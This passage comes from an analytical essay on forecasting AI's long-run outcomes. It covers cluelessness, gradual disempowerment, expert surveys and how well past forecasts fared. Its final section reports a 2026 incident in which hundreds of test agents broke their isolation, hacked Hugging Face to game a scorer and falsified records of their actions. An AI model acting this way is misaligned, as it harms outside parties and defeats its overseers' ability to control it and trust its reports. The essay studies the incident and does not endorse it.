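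The lack of evidence also affects forecasts of middle outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but anyone who calls a moderate future the median is claiming that better and worse futures each have at most a 50% chance. That claim has no more support from a reference class or precise model than a figure for extinction does. But the claim about the median requires less precision, because people whose estimates of extinction differ greatly can still agree on it.

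Where experts do give probabilities, their forecasts show how much a median can leave out. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's estimates of how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to an effect about as large as electricity's, 24% to one comparable with agriculture's, and 11% to one comparable with the rise of humans. Electricity is the median, which fits the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. But the experts gave a combined 35% to the two larger effects, which could be good or bad, and a plan made only for the median would ignore them.

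People who can't agree on a single probability may still agree on a range, and that can be enough to reject some options. Suppose the chance of extinction lies between 0.1% and 10%, and extinction counts as a loss of 10,000. An early-warning system costs 0.5 and reduces the risk by a tenth. A well-designed halt to AI development costs 100 and halves the risk, while a badly designed one costs 120 and reduces it by 40%. The table shows each option's expected gain, net of cost.

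| Option | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early-warning system | +0.5 | +9.5 | +99.5 |
| Well-designed halt | −95 | −50 | +400 |
| Badly designed halt | −116 | −80 | +280 |

At every probability in the range, the early-warning system is better than doing nothing, and the well-designed halt is better than the badly designed one. The government can therefore reject two of its four options without settling on a probability. The choice between the early-warning system and the well-designed halt depends on whether the risk is above about 2.5%, and people who disagree about that will need some further rule for deciding.

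The range itself needs justification. If the risk could be below 0.05%, the early-warning system might cost more than it is worth, and a skeptic such as Prakash Narayanan would say it does.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that a probability of doom on its own doesn't show what a policy would change. If astronomers were certain that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could put the risk of an impact near zero, even though someone would still have to deflect it. Astronomers can avoid this confusion by estimating the risk if people do nothing. "Doing nothing" is much harder to define for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a good product. Governments therefore need estimates of the risk with and without a given policy, and for some policies experts can't even agree on whether the risk would rise or fall.

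### Not knowing whether an action helps or harms

Philosophers were discussing this problem, which they call cluelessness, well before the present debate about AI. Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when both of them, and then many other people, get to places and meet each other. Some of those people will conceive a different child as a result, and everything that child does will be a consequence of the help. Such effects matter far more than one safe crossing, and nobody can foresee them.

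An action's good and bad effects probably won't cancel out. If an action has 1,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will be about 25 away from zero on average. With a million effects, it will be about 800 away.

A better answer is that we have no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to a future dictator than that not helping her will. If the two possibilities are equally probable, they make no difference to the expected value of helping. The philosopher James Lenman objected in 2000 that this answer relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities for possibilities when the evidence favors none of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about the next book to come off a shelf could give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not red, or one tenth,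 because there are ten possible colors.

Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule, but thinks it holds in the case of the old lady, because every story about the effects of helping her has an exact counterpart about not helping. She calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

Greaves is more worried about complex cluelessness, in which people have real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects but no agreed way to weigh them. Charities that give out bed nets against malaria save children's lives, which changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and they are not symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, rejects her distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

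A pause in training new AI models, for example, could leave the world either safer or more dangerous when training resumed. Barak thinks it could give safety research time to catch up and calm the race between companies. But if companies could keep selling existing models, they might compete even harder for customers during the pause. Countries might do as much research as the rules allowed, and today's leading companies might become harder to challenge.

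Greaves suggests that someone in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. On a permissive rule, an action is then acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied a rule of this kind to the causes recommended by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. He argued that once long-run effects count, the rule doesn't support their usual rankings. A government that followed the rule might find both pausing and not pausing acceptable.

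More evidence can sometimes settle the matter. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points if it calmed the race, and raise it by one point if it made the race worse. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a one in three chance of calming the race. People who can say only that this chance is between 20% and 60% don't know whether to support the pause. If they studied how to verify a pause, and whether it should cover sales as well as training, they might narrow the range to between 40% and 60%, and the pause would reduce the expected risk at every estimate in that range.

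Cluelessness gives little reason to focus on moderate outcomes, because even policies on ordinary harms have unpredictable effects. Greaves points out that governments face complex cluelessness when they decide whether to raise taxes for education, as individuals do when they choose a job, and that most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. The effects of policies on present AI harms are also hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to deal with discrimination, but warn that classifying all uses of AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk could hold back harmless ones. Looking only at the next ten years would make effects easier to predict, but it would not exclude extinction, which Hubinger thinks could happen within that time.

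### What is left of the objection

Limited attention forces governments to prioritise, but they can prioritise among actions rather than outcomes, and they must do so whichever part of the range they care about. The lack of reliable probabilities is a bigger obstacle. It undermines any policy whose value depends on whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 5%, and it is a good reason to demand more than a survey result before accepting a burdensome restriction. Governments can still adopt precautions that impose little burden and would be worthwhile across the plausible range. Cluelessness is a serious problem when comparing the effects of policies over thousands of years, but a much smaller one when trying to prevent deaths in the next decade.

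Supporters of a middle focus have one advantage here, since they can more often check whether their policies worked. Otherwise, the objection shows only that people need some rule for deciding what to leave out, not which rule is better. Concentrating on moderate outcomes is one such rule. Bostrom's maxipok, which is to concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe, is another, and it reduces what people have to consider just as effectively.

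## Whether outcomes will bunch in the middle or at the ends

A rule that excludes the extreme outcomes does little harm if they are improbable, but a lot if they are more likely than the moderate ones. People who argue about this often confuse how much AI will change the world with how good or bad the changed world will be. A future could be unrecognizable and still only moderately good, so an argument that change will be either slight or enormous doesn't by itself show that the outcome will be wonderful or terrible.

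### Why the middle might be thin

People often expect advanced AI to speed up research while the rest of society carries on as before. Some animal advocates, for instance, expect AI to make meat grown from cells cheap, but expect farm lobbies to keep blocking it. Their critics reply that an AI system able to do the biology could also do the work of the lobbyists, lawyers, campaigners and officials, so there is no reason to expect today's politics to survive. The critics consider only two kinds of future plausible. Either AI progress stops, because of a technical barrier or because people halt it, or superintelligence changes almost everything.

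AI that improves itself would make middle outcomes even less likely, because it might not remain just a very useful tool for long. Systems that thought a hundred times as fast as humans would do 500 years of thinking in five years, and someone from 1520 would have found little familiar in 2020. Even systems that stopped improving at the level of a very able person could put nearly everyone out of work.

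This argument doesn't show how long the transition would take. A society in which AI did half of all jobs would be a middling future, and if that stage lasted thirty years, it would fill most of a working life. Five centuries of progress also required experiments, construction and political struggles, and faster thinking wouldn't speed up all of these.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, but they too see little middle ground between their view and the scenario in *AI 2027*. In their guide, they wrote that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. The two views rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, so combining parts of each risks contradiction. For example, it would be odd to believe both that laws and institutions will restrain AI however capable it becomes and that a jump in capability will overwhelm them.

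This matters to anyone who is unsure which view is right. A planner might see a 70% chance that AI will take 50 years to transform the economy and a 30% chance that it will take five. The average is 36.5 years, which neither view predicts. A plan for that date would be somewhat early in the first case and decades late in the second, so the planner would do better to keep both dates in mind than to plan for the average.

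But the same guide leaves more room for middle outcomes than the remark about being wrong wholesale suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and a reader can consistently accept one set without the other. AI might therefore spread slowly through the economy and still escape control in one of the few places that adopted it early. Or it might transform the economy quickly while people kept it in check, which would bring about Aaronson and Barak's Futurama scenario early.

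### What could fill the middle

Slow adoption is the most familiar reason to expect moderate outcomes. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in *FP! Week In Review #41* (July 2026), thought the technology was advancing extremely fast but that companies would take a while to reorganize around it. He pointed out that people had promised driverless taxis everywhere many years ago. The same newsletter mocked *AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, for a scenario in which the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. Five years of doubling would make the economy 32 times as large. Finding this absurd isn't evidence against it, but growth on that scale would need mines, power stations and factories, which take time to build however clever the designer is.

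The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in a September 2026 essay that material and political limits would cap the growth AI could bring, but he took some of the disaster scenarios more seriously. He had already written in *Delegation and Destruction* that learning more about AI's possible future had made him better appreciate its real dangers.

The two halves of Fukuyama's position are consistent, because limits on growth may make the best outcomes less likely without changing the chance of the worst. Ending poverty requires building things and winning political support in nearly every country, while an engineered virus might need only one laboratory. In a forecast with a 20% chance of utopia, a 70% chance of a moderate outcome and a 10% chance of extinction, limits on growth might move 15 percentage points from utopia to the moderate outcome and leave the chance of extinction at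 10%. The moderate outcome would then have an 85% chance. With the values used at the start (+100, +10 and −100), the expected value would fall from 17 to 3.5, and a government would have more reason to worry about extinction, because the possible benefits would offset less of the risk.

Alignment might also succeed in part. The next table shows two invented forecasts that give the same small chance to complete success.

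| Outcome | If partial success helps | If only full success helps |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fully solved, utopia | 1% | 1% |
| Advanced AI never built | 1% | 1% |
| Good world with partly aligned AI | 48% | 0% |
| Bad world with partly aligned AI | 49% | 1% |
| Everyone dies | 1% | 97% |

The forecasts differ over whether a small error in a powerful system's goals would do little damage. The damage would stay small if people or other AI systems could notice and correct the error, as voters sometimes correct a bad government. If the system could prevent correction, the error would persist and its effects might grow until nothing people valued was left.

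In *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, says Boaz Barak wants to keep people able to make corrections by using AI to monitor and control other AI. Well-aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will lose control on the present path, and his plan requires a cap on the speed of progress that he doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz considers every such arrangement either worse than handing power to AI systems or too unstable to last, and concludes that the only good alternative is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, a world of partly aligned AI under human control would be temporary.

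Competition is another possible stabilizer. In his debate with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan called AI a multiplayer game. He argued that no single system can take control of the future, because many companies and countries are building AI and somebody has to pay for every data center. He believes this even though he expects AI to start improving itself within a year. But he also gave a 5% chance that silicon replaces every human body by 2050, which few people would call a moderate outcome. Competition may stop any one power from seizing everything and still push all of them toward an outcome none of them would have chosen.

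### How a moderate path can end at an extreme

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has argued that the ordinary harms of AI may add up to an existential one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

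Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings have made it hard to establish what is true, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak. None of this threatens human survival. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have suffered only a terrible month, but in this one, already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust their governments or each other riot instead of cooperating. Countries busy with their own crises can't organize a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

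Decisive and accumulative catastrophes would have very different warning signs. A decisive catastrophe would have a single cause, a superintelligence, so inspectors would know roughly what to look for, though they might have little time. An accumulative catastrophe would have many causes, each overseen by a different regulator, and Kasirzadeh worries that nobody would be tracking their combined effect. She wants governments to monitor how harms combine and to look for thresholds beyond which society can no longer recover.

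Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This supports the claim that a collapse could spread worldwide. It gives much less support to the claim that nobody could recover, since the world did recover from the pandemic, partly because its connections let researchers share data and vaccines. Kasirzadeh also doesn't estimate where the thresholds lie. Her thought experiment shows how moderate harms could add up to an extreme one, but not how probable that is.

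*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path that requires no crash. Economies and governments currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a bigger reason is that these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A person can buy coffee on almost any street because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too.

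The process starts when AI systems become cheaper and better than people at almost every job. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in charge falls behind its rivals. Companies and students then have less reason to invest in human skills, which makes the next round of replacement easier.

As governments and companies stop needing people, they lose much of their reason to please them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI also ran its police and army, officials would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse an order, and protests would lose much of their force.

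Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. If the state paid everyone a basic income to replace lost wages, people could still buy goods, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies enriched by automation could also use some of their profits to lobby against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder end point relative disempowerment. People might be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, yet have almost no say in where their society was going. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. This could end in human extinction. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

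For a long time, this future would look like the middle of the range. Each year would bring some lost jobs and some cheaper goods, as the normal-technology view predicts. A forecaster could correctly predict a moderate outcome for 2035 even if the final outcome was extreme. Anyone who says that outcomes will bunch in the middle therefore has to specify the date they mean.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but doesn't show that the slide would be irreversible. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Strong institutions may survive the loss of the dependence that helped create them, at least for some decades.

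The main criticism of both accounts, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that they leave out conflict. In Kasirzadeh's scenario and in that of Kulveit and colleagues, almost every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unlike any earlier period of technological change. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's remark that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. People interpret what is happening to them and organize against it, and their reaction helps determine what happens next. The standard example is a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will.

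Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They asked whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answered that economic, cultural and political pressures would undermine each attempt. Their answer is more convincing for the late stages than the early ones. While states still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, those people can strike, vote and refuse to cooperate, and the reaction to Coxon's resignation showed how quickly politicians can respond to alarm. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will resist before they lose the means to do so.

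Jedlička's criticism gives little support to the view that outcomes will be moderate, though. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people *expecting* transformative AI, whether or not it arrives. Resistance could slow AI down and keep outcomes near the middle, or it could cause a political upheaval that no model of AI includes. He expects futures to branch and reverse more than the gradual scenarios allow, which widens the range of outcomes at least as much as it adds moderate ones.

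### Whether a surviving world would be close to the best one

So far, "the good end" has meant something like a world without poverty or disease. William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, measure futures against the best humanity could feasibly achieve, and the middle looks very different on that scale.

Forethought's *Better Futures* divides the value of the future into two factors. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is how good the future would be on average if we do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. If they were exactly 80% and 10%, the future would be worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of what it could be. Removing every existential risk would raise this to 10%. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would achieve just as much,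 and Flourishing could still rise much further. This calculation leaves out how hard each factor is to improve, so someone who knows how to make extinction less likely, but has no idea how to make the distant future better, should still work on reducing extinction risk.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure for Flourishing in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it has at least 50%. They argue that only a narrow range of futures would be even mostly great, and that many futures that seemed fantastically advanced would fall far short.

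One of their models treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between zero and one. The factors might include whether people treat digital minds well, if those can suffer, and whether they put the resources of space to good use. A society that scored 80% on each of ten factors would reach only 11% of the best feasible value. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a forum essay, makes the same point, arguing that a near-best future has to get every important moral question right. People have made morally important decisions, such as building the first factory farm, without consulting moral philosophers. Superintelligent advisers might help, which is partly why the essay puts the chance of a near-best future as high as about one in ten.

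*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can never produce a negative total, although a civilization that spread factory farming to other planets might be worse than no civilization. The result also depends on the number of factors. With 200 of them at 80% each, the future would be about 4 × 10^-20 as valuable as the best one, and even a nearly hopeless attempt to improve Flourishing would seem more important than preventing extinction. Nobody knows whether the right number is 10 or 200, or whether the factors multiply at all.

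A near-best future could be likely even if few possible futures are that good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. The chance of a near-best future therefore depends on whether people with power would aim for one and whether they could agree on what it was.

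*Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), an essay for Forethought, argues that Bostrom's maxipok rule makes sense only if futures are dichotomous, meaning that nearly all of them are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. If so, avoiding the worthless ones is all that matters. The essay examines several reasons to think futures are dichotomous. One is that societies that survive might converge on a near-best form over time. Another is that there might be a limit to how valuable any future can be, in which case many different futures could lie close to the limit.

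MacAskill and Assadi reject the dichotomy. They think that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people can influence what gets locked in. A world run forever by a fairly decent elite would be neither near-best nor worthless, and someone who followed maxipok might do nothing to improve on it.

A commenter on Forethought's summary replied that Forethought had attacked too extreme a version of the claim that outcomes will bunch at the ends. A weaker version holds that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. By the usual definition, a world locked in at 10% of the best would already be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone in it were content. Following Maxipok would then mean preventing that world too, but Maxipok would no longer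 be a simple rule about survival.

Whether futures bunch together can thus depend on the yardstick. The following forecast uses invented figures.

| Future | Probability | Value if today's world is worth 1 | Share of best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| Much like today | 30% | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Far better than today | 50% | 100 | 0.01% |
| Best feasible | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100% |

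By ordinary standards, 80% of the probability lies between the extremes, and half of it is on a world that most people would be delighted to live in. On Forethought's scale, the first three rows are almost indistinguishable, and nearly all the probability lies at the bottom. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning against reading too much into this. The joy and freedom in a world worth a tiny fraction of the best would still be real, and might exceed all the good humanity has achieved so far. A government answerable to living people has good reason to use the ordinary scale, but it would also have reason to avoid making any arrangement permanent, because its successors may learn that something much better was possible.

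### What AI researchers expect

In late 2023, the research project AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of how experts spread probability across good and bad outcomes, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts asked them to assume that AI would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). On average, they put roughly a third of the probability on the two extremes combined and about a fifth on "more or less neutral". The average for "extremely bad" was 9% and the median was 5%.

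Estimates were higher when the survey asked directly about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Average answers ranged from 14% to 19%, depending on whether the question set a time limit and whether it mentioned losing control of AI. Those questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction, which may explain some of the difference. People also tend to give an outcome less probability when they have to divide a fixed total among several outcomes.

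Those answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. Newer forecasts also spread widely, although none is an exact repeat. Metaculus forecasts from November 2025 put a combined 55% on Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the worlds in which AI remains a human tool. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a wide spread of estimates, but these were about how large the change would be, not whether it would be good.

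The AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers were individually unsure which end of the range the world was heading for, and that the spread in their average forecast didn't come only from mixing confident optimists with confident pessimists. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

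## How well past expectations covered what happened

Nobody can check a forecast of AI's long-run outcome yet, but many shorter-term forecasts from past years can now be compared with what happened. The comparison shows how often events fell outside what people expected and whether the misses were mostly in one direction.

### Social effects

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that most observers had been surprised by the spread of AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and by some of the harm from chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, including the delusions called "AI psychosis". They added that the AI election manipulation many people had thought imminent had not materialized.

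Both mistakes were about moderate outcomes. Most observers missed one nearby harm and braced for another that didn't come. Supporters of a middle focus argue that people foresee nearby harms better than distant ones, and that may be true despite these two cases. The election case is also hard to judge, because a false alarm and a warning that people heeded can look the same afterward.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, published the essay "What 2026 looks like" in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about where AI is heading, found its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". Its predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast with one of them. Their assessment dates from September 2025, before 2026 had begun.

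Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its social effects, which emerge from how people and technology interact. They say no one can predict the social effects three to five years ahead, even if AI gained no new abilities. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions of a moderate future as much as those of an extreme one, because how good or bad a future is depends largely on what happens to society.

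People who forecast AI's progress have also misjudged how much the public would care. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in a survey of predictions for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, but too low on revenue and too high on how prominent an issue AI would become. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread reached its huge audience the following September, so the forecasters may just have expected public attention too soon.

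### Capabilities

The 2022 tournament that produced such different estimates of extinction risk also included questions about nearer events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four were about AI's abilities. Three of these used benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

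| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about one in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would be wrong on all four. The table therefore shows something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

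The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 and 600,000 tons. So the forecasters underestimated software but overestimated two technologies that require expensive equipment. This fits the view that progress is slower where people have to build things, though two cases are weak evidence for it.

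Some forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the group's *AI 2027* scenario with events and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

A few months later, forecasters again underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four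 fifths of the increase the experts expected by December had already happened.

Experts could predict the direction in which AI's abilities would develop and still get the dates badly wrong. They sometimes expected entirely different social problems from the ones that arose.

### What the two camps agreed on

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about the long run, but several of their writers found that they expected much the same of the next few years. A two-day workshop in July 2025 had produced no strong disagreements about the near term. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini drafted it, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

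They expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did when they wrote. People would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science on its own. "Strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not exist yet. *AI 2027* only barely agreed with this last point. Its median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than those it gave in April.

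Within about six months, a mathematical result cast doubt on the prediction about science. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old open problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes this as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics.

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. The mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991 that waves can focus extremely sharply only for very short times. The models produced the proof on 18 October, and a version that a computer could check was ready the next day, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Mathematicians had proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension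 and also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reported that OpenAI announced this proof on 26 October, together with a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that no method can solve a certain basic logic problem much faster than an exponentially long search. Most computer scientists believed it, and hundreds of papers had relied on it, so the disproof was unexpected both as a result in computer science and as something AI could do.

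The joint statement's prediction has failed for mathematics and theoretical computer science, more than two years before the date it was about. Its defenders could object that OpenAI's researchers chose the problems they tested the model on in May. But human scientists often work on problems posed by others, and they still get credit for independent discoveries when they solve them. Defenders could also say that mathematics isn't science in the usual sense, because a proof needs no laboratory. The prediction is easier to defend for sciences that depend on experiments, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outside world to determine the pace of progress.

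On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime. OpenAI had proved that version in October.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2030. That question will stay open for some time because the Clay Institute must accept a solution, which it can do no sooner than two years after publication, as the forecaster Dan Mayland explained in the Forecasting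 Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mayland put the chance at 40% and suspected that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

Writers who feared superintelligence had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long before it was proved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that in a 2014 book, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent that is asked to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the proof by calling the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The article raises the possibility that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, so the same AI might struggle to plan a wedding. So far, an extreme advance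 in one ability has come without an extreme outcome. This is consistent with both views, since Yudkowsky was warning of a danger still ahead.

The rest of the joint statement has held up better. People still do most jobs, and strong AGI as the statement defines it does not exist. The writers also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, because rare errors are hard to eliminate. That date is three years away, so this can't be checked yet.

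They also expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests failed to detect, and gave this as a reason not to trust such systems with much power. But they had predicted that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods. The events of July 2026 supported the warning about misalignment but counted against the prediction that AI would mostly be a tool.

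### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, some of the agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

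Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they reached their answers, so they tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsifications, all of them small. OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

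OpenAI set the investigation's dates and questions and could remove confidential material, though the investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

Even Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she listed five things she had been wrong about. She had assumed that a few agents got out separately and wanted to steal the answers. She had not expected hundreds to cooperate, or some to risk failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the result. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that the next group of agents might hide its tracks too well to give such a clear warning. A reader suggested a simpler explanation,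 that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. The two accounts are compatible, because people who fear a takeover mostly expect it to begin that way.

People had for decades described machines that pursue a goal regardless of what their makers want, so the break-in was not strictly an unknown problem. A moderator of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, made this point when recommending the report, which the forum republished as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. The moderator had expected ruthless and deceptive behavior in general, but had not accurately predicted details such as agents recruiting other agents, or that this would happen as early as 2026. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot* goes further and argues that little about the break-in was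 new.

The details still matter to anyone preparing for such an event. An inspector who expects a single rogue agent will examine agents one at a time, and may find nothing alarming in any one record when hundreds of agents have divided up the work. The incident showed that a familiar kind of future has versions that call for different precautions, rather than adding a new kind.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the break-in as an ordinary accident of a complex technology. It takes the term "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, who argued after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that even flawless management could not prevent every failure in such systems. Its main comparison is with the Morris worm of 1988, a program a graduate student wrote to measure the size of the internet. A bug made it spread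 out of control and stall about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. This led to the first computer emergency response team, although an international network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. On this reading, an accident that does little damage and can be understood afterwards is valuable because it prepares people for deliberate attacks.

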